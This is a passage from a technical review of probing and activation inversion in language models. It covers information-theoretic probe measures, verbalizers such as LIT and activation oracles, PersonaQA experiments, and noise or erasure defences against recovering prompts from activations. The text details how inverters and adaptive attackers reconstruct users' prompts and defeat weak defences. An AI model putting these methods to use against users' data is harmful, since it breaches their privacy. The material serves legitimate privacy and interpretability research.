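The two sides differ by the average mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A weak probe leaves a large gap and so underestimates the information. In this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

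They acknowledge an awkward consequence of this argument. They assume that different sentences give different activations in BERT, the model they studied. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for left-to-right models. Under this assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT.

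Their experiments used deep probes, choosing the best of 50 for each estimate. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits, and fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the same or slightly worse in the other six. But if BERT's activations identify the word, they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's vectors do. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the worse results to limited training data and conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, though they don't offer a measure of this.

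Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do offer one. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, but Bob needs the probe too, so its cost counts:

description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|zᵢ)

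where p(yᵢ|zᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the right label for word i. One way to pay for the probe is to send the labels in instalments. Alice sends the first 0.1% without any compression. She and Bob both train the same probe on these and use it to compress the next instalment, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the later instalments are cheap.

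Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a larger probe. At ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its sentence, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 302,000 for the random labels and only 173,000 for the real ones. At the next layer, the gap widened to 515,000 bits for random labels and 96,000 for real ones. Across ten probe designs at the input layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

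Voita and Titov's other way of counting bits removes unnecessary units from the probe during training. It cut each hidden layer from 1,000 units to between 33 and 75 for the real labels, but left between 137 and 481 for the random ones. Learning the real labels therefore took both a smaller probe and fewer examples, which they take as two signs of the same regularity.

The right choice of probe depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone protecting users' text should assume that an attacker will use the strongest reader available to them, so a small probe's failure to recover the text doesn't show that it is safe. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) supports this with a proof that if no reader in a large class can tell apart inputs that share a label, no reader in a smaller class within it can either. Protection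 against small readers doesn't guarantee protection against large ones.

Someone studying the model itself has more reason to use a simple probe, because the next layer can do only limited computation on what it receives. But choosing a simple probe still means guessing which information the model can use. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that linear decoding assumes certain formats are usable, and that a system may contain easily decodable information that never affects its behaviour.

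Description length seems most useful when training examples are hard to produce. A reader that needs many examples is only a minor inconvenience to an attacker who wants to recover inputs, but it could make an attack on training targets impractical, since each example may be a separately fine-tuned model.

### What a readout adds to a baseline

An observer often knows something already and wants to know what the readout adds. The usual approach is to train one probe on the readout and another on the baseline, which is what the observer already knows, then subtract one score from the other. The result can be badly wrong. In the coin example, suppose the observer knows the first toss and the readout contains only the second. Each toss alone gives 0 bits of information about the exclusive-or, so the subtraction gives 0, even though the two tosses together determine it.

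Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both. They train one probe on the baseline B alone, with zeros where the readout would go, and another on the baseline and the readout together. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, Z)

For the two tosses this is 1 bit if the reader has a hidden layer and 0 if it is linear.

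Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and took the input layer as their baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's, ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits about parts of speech and its second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent drop between the layers therefore came from the second layer losing information that the baseline already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information that isn't available at the input layer also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested. Conditional probing did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

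In the same paper, Hewitt and colleagues reply to Pimentel and colleagues, who argued from mutual information that probing may not make sense. A system that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT, but would be far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure.

Conditional probing also suits auditors, who usually have the prompt and could use it as the baseline. In a single model with fixed weights, the prompt determines the activations, so they can't add mutual information to it, but they can add usable information because the model has done computation that the auditor's reader may not be able to do. Across many models with different secrets, such as the Taboo models, the activations can add mutual information too.

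### Epiplexity

Usable information treats every reader in V as equally cheap. Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") instead puts a limit T on computing time and charges for the length of the program that makes the predictions. Among all programs P that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data and P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. For the best program P\*, the length |P\*| is the epiplexity, S_T(X). This is the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which is the part that still looks random. The sum resembles Voita and Titov's description length, but with an explicit time limit.

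A pseudorandom number generator shows why the two terms need separating. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true randomness. By Shannon's definition, the long string has no more entropy than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the string's entropy is close to the maximum and its epiplexity is close to a small constant, because there is almost nothing to learn from it.

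They found a similar contrast when they trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of three simple cell-updating rules. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, so it had little entropy or epiplexity. They made no progress on rule 30, so it had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. On rule 54, their loss kept falling as they used more computation, and they learned a lot of structure. An inverter's loss may therefore be high because its problem is like rule 54, where more computation helps, or because it is like rule 30, where a larger inverter would not help.

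A chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues comes closer to inversion. They trained models on games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the board means inferring the whole game. The two orders gave similar results with little computing power, but with more, putting the board first produced higher entropy, meaning the data was less predictable, and higher epiplexity, meaning the models learned more from it.

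Both quantities have conditional versions that could in principle describe an inverter. If X is the hidden text and Z the activations, H_T(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the text that remains within the time limit, and S_T(X|Z) is the length of the best inverter. Finzi and colleagues also allow conditioning on a fixed string, such as a model's weights. This would distinguish an attacker who has the weights and can use a short search program like SipIt from one who lacks them and may have to learn a large decoder.

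Measuring any of this is difficult because nobody can search through all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks and estimate the program's length from the area under the training-loss curve above its final level, which they describe as a heuristic. A more rigorous method, based on a second network that learns from the first, typically takes two to ten times as long. The quicker estimate is usually several times larger, although the two correlate well across the datasets they tried. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal that can be computed quickly at each step, which is needed to train a network directly for higher epiplexity. Epiplexity also usually grows with the amount of data and compute, so figures for two inversion problems are comparable only if the researchers used the same amount of each.

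## The view that readers supply much of what they seem to recover

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe could learn a task from its own training examples instead of reading the answer from the activations. This is harder to rule out with a verbalizer, because it is a complete language model that has learned a great deal about the world before it receives any activations.

Suppose a target model reads the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and a verbalizer, given only the activations, reports that the official currency is the New Zealand dollar. The activations may contain the currency because the target model inferred it while reading. Or the verbalizer could have recovered only the words "New Zealand" and supplied the dollar from facts learned in its own training.

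Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to tell these apart in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which first appeared in September 2025. They tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning facts that an observer can get only from a model's internals and not from its input text. A verbalizer that only repeats the input text, or adds common knowledge to it, is of little use to an auditor who already has that text.

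The experiments cover two methods. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the vectors for every token at one layer. Patchscopes needs no training and copies only the last token's vector into a fresh run of a language model, which then completes a phrase such as "The official currency of x". Li and colleagues copied the vector into each of the model's 32 layers in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

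### Answering from the text alone

Earlier papers on verbalizers had tested them on simple facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues took six of these tasks and gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 0.64, exactly the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, the text-only score was 0.68, against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. (Patchscopes turned out to be unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama 3 test in a different order, it averaged 0.49.)

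LIT beat the text-only model on two of the six Llama 3 tasks, naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and their positions (0.66 against 0.59). Its lead may come only from shorter answers, since the right answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, and LIT trains a verbalizer to answer briefly while an ordinary chat model often gives longer answers. Good scores on these tasks therefore show that the activations retain information about the input, but can't establish that the target model has added anything to it.

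The answers also depended on how Li and colleagues worded the question. In the coin example, when they asked for the official currency, LIT answered "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which repeats the input. When they asked for the monetary unit, it gave the New Zealand dollar. When the question stated that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### Answering from reconstructed text

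A verbalizer doesn't see the input text, so it can answer from the text only if it can recover enough of it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations from layer 15 back into text. They compared the reconstructions with the original passages using BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100.

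A Llama 3 inverter given the activations for every token scored 95, reconstructing the text nearly word for word. The best inverter given only the last token's activation scored 13. It often got the structure of the sentence right and the names wrong. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are football grounds, so a question about the sport would still get the right answer from the reconstruction, even though it names the wrong stadium.

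An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructions alone. These are the averages across the six tasks:

| What the reader receives | How it produces an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Llama 3 reads it | 0.64 |
| All activations at one layer | LIT | 0.64 |
| All activations at one layer | Llama 3 reads a reconstruction | 0.64 |
| One activation | Patchscopes, 32 tries | 0.38 |
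| One activation | Patchscopes, one try | 0.10 |
| One activation | Llama 3 reads T5-Base's reconstruction | 0.31 |
| One activation | Llama 3 reads Llama 3's reconstruction | 0.26 |

Because LIT and the reconstruction method had similar average scores, reconstruction would be enough to explain LIT's score, but this doesn't prove that LIT works by reconstructing text. The results also differed by task. LIT scored higher on athletes' sports and positions, while the reconstruction method scored higher on matching foods to countries.

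T5-Base, the inverter that did best with one activation, is an older Google model with about 220 million parameters. Llama 3 is more than thirty times larger, but T5-Base scored 13 on BLEU to Llama 3's 6, and its reconstructions led to better answers on four of the six tasks, even though Li and colleagues ran out of computing time before its training converged. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models have different architectures and Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 only through a small set of added weights.

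### Invented people

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that no other model could have learned. They invented 72 people, gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. Then they gave the target only a name, as in "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and asked the verbalizer about that person. They called the dataset PersonaQA and made three versions of it.

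In the original version the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz might come from Pakistan and like cricket. A verbalizer that outputs "Pakistan" may have read the country from the activations, or it may have recovered the name and inferred the country from it. In the shuffled version Aziz might come from China, so "China" suggests that the verbalizer read the country from the activations, while "Pakistan" suggests that it inferred the country from the name. The verbalizer can still be right by chance if it names something popular, such as football for the favourite sport. The fantasy version removes that possibility by using invented answers as well as invented names. For example, Thexyx Wyryx lives in Lumina and likes a dish called braiseroast.

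For country of origin, the Llama 3 results were:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When LIT read activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, it named the country that fitted the person's name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. This suggests that LIT recovered less from the activations than its advantage over the text-only model on the original version would indicate.

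Patchscopes seemed to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but it had 32 tries at each question, and a few answers are very common. When Li and colleagues asked a text-only model the same questions 32 times, it scored 19% on both.

On the fantasy version, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero for all six attributes, although the target recalled 50% to 92% of the facts when asked directly. The test is demanding because a verbalizer would have to spell out words it has never encountered, such as "braiseroast". The target had also received only a name, so it may not yet have retrieved the person's favourite food at the layers the verbalizers read.

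Li and colleagues checked this last possibility with a linear probe. They made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and trained the target model on all 200. They then trained the probe on the activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40. In the 2025 version of the paper, the probe averaged 25% accuracy, against about 10% for guessing, while both verbalizers scored zero. The probe, which had about 41,000 weights, apparently recovered information that an 8-billion-parameter verbalizer did not.

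The 2026 version complicates this. Li and colleagues first trained the verbalizers' underlying model on fantasy biographies, so that it knew the invented words. The verbalizers then matched or beat the probe on people the model hadn't seen. LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%, though Patchscopes still had its extra tries.

They then switched to a target model that had never learned about any of these people. A verbalizer that only translated activations should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. The verbalizers must therefore have supplied the answers themselves, either from facts they had memorized or by guessing answers that are common in the invented world.

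This also casts some doubt on the probe's 25%. Li and colleagues think the probe's answers probably came from the activations, since a probe has no knowledge of its own, but it can learn from its training examples which answers are common. The 10% figure for guessing assumes that all ten answers are equally common. Training the same probe on the target that never learned about these people would be a good check. If it scored only 10% there, the extra 15 points would have to come from what the other target had learned.

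### Replies from researchers who build verbalizers

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on their own 100-person re-creation of the shuffled dataset. They chose this version because its answers are words that models already know. As before, the oracles had trained only on the original models. On the open models, an untrained reader got about 5% of the answers right, and the fully trained oracles got about 14%. Oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, got 35%.

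Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes, so an oracle can't reach these scores just by reconstructing the name. Guessing popular answers could still explain part of them. The untrained reader is a weak baseline because training also teaches an oracle to answer in the expected form. A more informative baseline would be the trained oracle run on a target that was never trained on the biographies, as Li and colleagues did with their verbalizers.

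It is also unclear how high an oracle could score. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent these facts robustly. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for two of the model families were more accurate than the targets themselves.

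*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence against text reconstruction. It gives the same text to three Taboo models with different weights, all fine-tuned from the same base model. The verbalizer, which had trained only on the base model, gave a different answer for each model. If it had only been reconstructing the text, it would have given the same answer each time. It may still have supplied part of the answer, for instance by reading "something in the sky" from the activations and guessing "moon".

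*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to train oracles that rely less on the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the training questions by splitting a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. The researchers also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, used more text written by the target model, and increased the strength of the activations inside the oracle.

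The researchers measured the results on AObench, a new set of eleven tests designed to be hard to pass by reconstructing text. One of the tests, PersonaQA, asks about the target's system prompt. The average score, adjusted so that guessing gets zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The researchers nevertheless describe the gains in capability as marginal. They see the main improvement as ease of use, because the new oracles' answers are less vague and contain fewer invented details. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

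One AObench test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers change. Changed answers show that the oracle isn't using only the tokens at those positions. But activations also carry information about the earlier text, so an oracle could pass by reconstructing that text.

In another test, the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match Qwen3-8B, the target model, which answered the same question from the full text. With 50 activations, the oracle beat this text-only baseline, but its score was still low.

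In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), an inverter reconstructs a text from the last token's activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. Anyone can then read the text to see whether a mistake was already there or came from the second model.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on passages of up to 64 tokens, with one question about the gist of each passage and one about a detail. On Llama 3.1 8B's activations, their first inverter scored 0.46 overall, close to LIT (0.48) and activation oracles (0.42). They then had it produce eight reconstructions of each passage and trained it to prefer the better ones. After four rounds, it scored 0.61, and an inverter half its size scored 0.62.

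These questions were all about the input text, so the results aren't evidence about privileged information. They suggest that, for questions of this kind, a verbalizer does no better by answering directly than by writing out the text first. The size of the improvement is less certain because the same model supplied the training rewards and the final grades, and more than a third of the smaller inverter's outputs were heavily repetitive. The inverters may have learned partly to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

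### What the criticism leaves standing

How much this matters depends on what the observer already has. An eavesdropper doesn't have the text, so reconstructing it almost word for word from one layer is a successful attack. A reader's general knowledge can make the attack stronger, but it can also mislead the eavesdropper, who can't tell from the reconstruction "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005" that the year is correct and the stadium is wrong.

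An auditor who has the text benefits from a verbalizer only if it can report something that a text-only reader couldn't work out. For a single model with known weights, this may not be much. Early in the AObench project, a text-only model trained on the same questions as an oracle performed about as well. The researchers consider this weak evidence, but the result has a plausible explanation. The text-only model started as a copy of the target, so it could compute much the same activations by reading the same text.

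This no longer works if the target has learned something that the text-only reader hasn't, as in the Taboo models. The experiment with three models and one text shows that verbalizers can recover some of what the target has learned. It is harder to tell how much, because a larger verbalizer may read more from the activations and also add more of its own knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations, the new answer may well reflect what the target has learned.

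## The view that a readout can show a property and withhold the rest

A larger verbalizer may recover more from the same activations, but no reader can distinguish more possibilities than the readout has values. The fourth view is that a designer can use this limit by choosing a readout that reveals one property of a hidden text or training target but too little else for anyone to reconstruct it.

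A readout of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values. An attacker settles on one guess for each value, and so can name at most 2ᵇ different secrets in total. If no secret has a probability above p before the attacker sees the readout, then

chance of a correct guess ≤ 2ᵇ × p

The readout therefore multiplies the best chance of guessing by at most 2ᵇ. This holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the argument doesn't depend on how the attacker picks the guesses.

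Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry up to 20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits. Suppose the tokens are random and the attacker sees only an 8-bit score, such as a rating from 0 to 255 of how angry the text sounds. The attacker's chance of guessing the text is at most 1 in 2³⁰⁴, so in practice they cannot recover it from the score.

An attacker can guess a secret from the same score much more easily when there are few candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely secret words and the scoring rule uses all 256 values. An attacker who knows the rule and sees the score can guess correctly for 256 of the words, but for only one without the score. Ordinary sentences fall between these two cases because they are far more predictable than random tokens.

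Several small readouts can also add up to a large one. Forty different 8-bit readouts of the same text could together carry 320 bits, which is more than the 312 needed to identify it. The readouts may overlap, so this doesn't prove that an attacker could recover the text, but the bound no longer rules it out. (Sending the same score forty times adds nothing.)

The bound limits only exact recovery. Eight bits can hold the answers to eight yes-or-no questions about a text, and one bit is enough to reveal that its writer is ill. The bound also doesn't protect ordinary activations, which are far too large. At 16 bits per number, GPT-2 small's last-token vector has 12,288 bits. A designer who wants protection has to change the readout by training a narrow layer, erasing something from the activations or adding noise to them.

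### Training a narrow layer to keep one property

The information bottleneck is a method for training a readout to keep a property and drop everything else. If X is the input, Y the property and Z the readout, training looks for the Z that minimises

−I(Z; Y) + β I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards the readout for carrying the property. The second penalises it for carrying anything about the input, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

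Dubois and colleagues replace both terms with usable information, which counts only what a given class of readers V can extract. Suppose Y records whether a message is about health. The first term rewards a readout from which some reader in V can tell health messages from the others. For the penalty, they give each message a random label of 0 or 1 and train extra readers to predict these labels from the readouts, treating the health messages and the other messages separately. At the same time, they train the encoder that produces the readouts to make these predictions worse. If no reader in V can learn any such labelling, none of them can tell one health message from another.

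Dubois and colleagues designed the method to help classifiers work well on new examples, not to protect privacy. The privacy it could offer depends on which readers V contains. They prove that if V contains every possible reader, the method reduces to the ordinary information bottleneck. In that case, when the input determines the property, the ideal readout carries only the property. But an encoder can only be trained against readers of finite size, and an attacker may use a larger one.

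For a property chosen in advance, the simplest ideal readout is a one-bit answer, "health" or "not health". A narrow layer is probably worth using only when the recipient needs to process the readout further.

Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, proposes a commercial system of this kind. An encoder inside the organisation that holds the data turns each record into a short vector, and only the vectors leave. Training penalises prediction errors and the squared distance between each vector and the average of its class, which keeps records of the same class close together. Samuelson recommends giving no weight to reconstructing the input, and the system has no decoder.

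In a test on MNIST's handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 6,272 bits to two numbers (64 bits). A linear classifier identified the digit from these numbers with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 92.4% from the raw pixels. When the two numbers came from a network trained only to reconstruct the image, accuracy was 19.7%. The training objective therefore seems to strongly affect what a narrow readout keeps, although a nonlinear classifier might have done better on the reconstruction network's numbers.

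Samuelson claims that inverting such vectors is "logically impossible", even for an idealised attacker. That is true of recovering every conceivable image, because there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images and only 2⁶⁴ codes, so many images must share a code. But an attacker cares only about images that might plausibly occur. MNIST has 70,000 images, and 64 bits are more than enough to give each its own code.

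Whether each image has its own code depends on how completely the encoder merges images of the same digit. Perfect merging would leave ten codes, or about 3.3 bits. Anything less leaves small differences that an accuracy test doesn't measure and an attacker may be able to magnify. The design also assumes that only trusted people can use the encoder, because anyone who can submit images and see the resulting codes can train an inverter on them.

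### Erasing one property

Concept erasure does the reverse. It removes one property, such as the writer's gender, from the activations and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

The linear version starts with the line joining the average activation for texts by women to the average for texts by men. It removes each activation's component along that line. The two groups then have the same average activation, so any linear score, w·z + c, also has the same average in both. A linear reader could still give different texts different scores, but the penalty for wrong answers grows faster than the reward for right ones, so varying the scores can only raise its loss. It does best by giving every text the same score, which means the activations hold exactly zero usable information about the property for a linear reader.

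A nonlinear reader may still recover the property in full after linear erasure. An extreme case is the exclusive-or of two coin tosses, which is whether they differ. Matching and differing tosses already have the same average, so linear erasure would change nothing, and a small nonlinear reader would recover the property correctly every time.

A property is hidden from every reader only if the activations have the same distribution in both groups, not just the same average. Designers usually aim for this by training an encoder against an adversary that tries to recover the property, much as Dubois and colleagues do with their random labels. If a reader can recover the text and the text reveals the writer's gender, the reader can recover the gender too, so complete erasure has to remove every name, pronoun and turn of phrase that reveals it.

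Erasing a few directions does very little to hide the text as a whole. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) removed 128 of the 4,096 directions in Mistral 7B's activations, choosing those to which the model's predictions seemed most sensitive. The typical distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour stayed above 93% of its original value, and the model's predictions hardly changed.

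### Adding noise where the model is least sensitive

Most of Bell's May 2026 paper is about noise. The readout is the last token's activation at one layer, a vector h of d numbers. The defender adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to h before anyone stores or sends it. A matrix Σ, the noise covariance, records how much noise is in each direction. The defender wants the later layers to keep making good predictions from the noisy vector, but also wants to prevent an attacker from telling which prompt it came from.

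Bell measures the damage to the predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's distribution over next tokens without noise and q is the distribution with it, this is

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

summed over all tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A divergence of 7 nats means that, for tokens the undisturbed model would produce, the disturbed model's probability is typically about e⁷, or 1,100, times too low.

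Fisher information makes it possible to estimate this cost in advance. It is a matrix F that measures how strongly the predictions react to small changes in the activation. For each possible next token, take the gradient g of its log-probability with respect to the activation. F is the average of the products ggᵀ, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. For small noise,

expected KL ≈ ½ tr(FΣ)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If each number in the activation gets its own independent noise with variance sᵢ, this is simply half the sum of Fᵢᵢsᵢ.

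Suppose the defender is willing to spend K nats. Bell's diagonal release sets

Σ = (2K/d) diag(1/Fᵢᵢ)

so that numbers the model is insensitive to get more noise and each of the d numbers uses up an equal share, K/d, of the budget.

An attacker who knows Σ can take the noise into account. The Euclidean attacker picks the candidate prompt whose activation is nearest to the noisy vector in ordinary distance. The adaptive attacker uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions with more noise. If two equally likely prompts have activations that differ by δ, the adaptive attacker confuses them with probability

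Φ(−½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. No other attacker can do better on such a pair.

In an example with two numbers, let F = diag(100, 1) and K = 0.5, so the model is a hundred times more sensitive to the first number than to the second. The diagonal release adds noise with variance 0.5/100 = 0.005 to the first number and 0.5 to the second. This noise meets the constraint, since ½(100 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5 = K.

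Suppose two prompts have activations that differ by (0, 3). Then δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 3²/0.5 = 18. Half its square root is about 2.12, so the attacker confuses the prompts about 2% of the time. For prompts that differ by (0.1, 0), δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 0.1²/0.005 = 2, and the attacker confuses them about 24% of the time. The table compares this allocation with two others that use the same budget.

| Noise design | Variances | Confused if they differ by (0, 3) | Confused if they differ by (0.1, 0) |
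|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 0.0099 and 0.0099 | practically never | 31% |
| Diagonal release | 0.005 and 0.5 | 2% | 24% |
| All noise on the second number | 0 and 1 | 7% | never |

An advantage of the diagonal release is that prompts are hard to tell apart only if the model treats them alike, which is close to what the fourth view requires. δᵀFδ, which measures how differently the model treats two prompts, is 9 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The attacker's signal, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is exactly twice that for each pair.

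Repeated readouts weaken the protection, as expected from the counting argument. Bell proves that the signals from independently noised copies add. If the attacker sees four noisy copies of the same activation, the signal for the second pair rises from 2 to 8, and the chance of confusion falls from 24% to about 8%.

### Why more dimensions make it harder

When F is diagonal, the diagonal release multiplies δᵀFδ by d/(2K). That factor is 2 in the two-dimensional example. With the same budget, it is 768 in GPT-2 small, where d is 768, because the defender has to spread half a nat over 768 numbers. If two prompts have δᵀFδ = 1, the attacker confuses them 24% of the time in the example but less than once in 10⁴¹ attempts in GPT-2 small.

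Bell proves that no other Gaussian noise avoids this in the worst case. Consider every difference δ for which δᵀFδ is at most ρ². For any Σ within the budget, at least one of these differences satisfies

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≥ ρ²d/(2K)

The proof rescales the space so that the model is equally sensitive in every direction. The noise variances along the d axes then add up to at most 2K, so at least one is no larger than 2K/d, and an attacker can look along that axis. The defender does best by making all the variances equal, which means setting Σ = (2K/d)F⁻¹. If the noise on each number must be independent, and the analysis uses only F's diagonal entries, the unique best choice is the diagonal release.

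The theorem covers all differences of a certain size, including many that no two real prompts produce. It shows that Gaussian noise can't be safe for every conceivable pair without significant degradation, but Bell acknowledges that real prompts might differ in less revealing directions. An experiment is needed to find out whether they do.

### Noise that fooled only the weaker attacker

Bell began with noise designed to defeat the Euclidean attacker. The method puts all the noise in directions where prompts differ a lot but the model is insensitive. On Mistral 7B, it used 128 directions at the middle layer. The attacker had to pick the right prompt from 500 candidates. It succeeded 7% of the time with this noise, compared with 93% to 95% with other kinds of noise that harmed the model's predictions about as much.

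The improvement vanished when Bell gave the attacker the noise covariance. This adaptive attacker found the right prompt every time, at every noise level. The noise covered only 128 of 4,096 dimensions, so the attacker could use the other 3,968, which had no noise.

The last row of the table above shows the same weakness. Suppose two prompts differ by (0.1, 3). Noise in the second number causes the Euclidean attacker to make a mistake about 7% of the time. The adaptive attacker is never wrong because it compares only the first number, which has no noise.

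Bell then ran a much larger test on five models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters, using 32 combinations of model and layer and a bank of 50,000 candidates. The test covered 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise. A setting had moderate utility if the model's top next token stayed the same at least half the time, and moderate privacy if the best attacker found the right prompt at most half the time. None of the settings achieved both.

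No setting passed even when the utility requirement was relaxed to 20% agreement. At 10%, three settings passed, all in the earliest layers of GPT-2 small. The rest either left the prompt easy to identify or ruined the predictions. The "empty middle" in the paper's title refers to this lack of settings that avoid both problems.

At the highest noise level in the main comparison, only the diagonal release held the best attacker's success to 0.1% or less at all 32 points. But the designs didn't do equal damage at that level, which favored the diagonal release. When Bell compared noise shapes on equal budgets, exactly this shape had the smallest measured worst-case signal at only one of the 32 points. On Mistral 7B and the two largest models, the attacker often succeeded less with equal noise in all directions.

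Adding noise during training does not protect new prompts from being recovered. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 small with a differentially private method, which adds noise to the weight updates to limit what the finished model reveals about any one training example. The attacker still identified every new prompt from its activation, because the method protects only the training data.

### What a learned inverter could recover

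Picking a prompt from a bank is easier than writing it from scratch, so Bell also trained inverters on GPT-2 small. The first had 57 million parameters and received only the last token's activation, without noise. After training on 500,000 examples, it got 7.8% of the tokens right and never recovered a whole 32-token prompt.

The second had nearly the same design but saw the activation at every position. Bell trained a separate copy for each kind of noise, so that it could adapt to the defence, and tested it on 500 prompts.

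| Noise | Whole prompts recovered | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every direction | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Diagonal release | 0% | 1.1% |

The jump from 0% to 94% without noise came from giving the inverter more activations, not more parameters. The 1.1% in the last row may come only from guessing common tokens, but Bell didn't check this by testing an inverter that received no activations.

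The fall from 94% to 0% is much less useful than it sounds. At this setting, the diagonal noise raised GPT-2 small's loss by 9.5 to 13.6 nats, depending on the layer. Giving every one of its 50,257 tokens the same probability would raise the loss by at most ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats, so a server that received these activations would do roughly as well by ignoring them. The equal noise raised the loss by only about 4.8 nats on average, so the table also doesn't compare the two designs at the same increase in loss.

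An inverter's failure can also be misleading. The noise that the adaptive attacker had defeated completely on Mistral 7B reduced the single-vector inverter's accuracy on GPT-2 small from 7.8% of tokens to 0.9%. Training the inverter on this noise raised that only to 1.7%. The information was still there, because most directions were clean, but the inverter didn't learn to use it. A defender who tested only against this inverter would have chosen one of the least safe designs.

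### Other readouts and redesigned models

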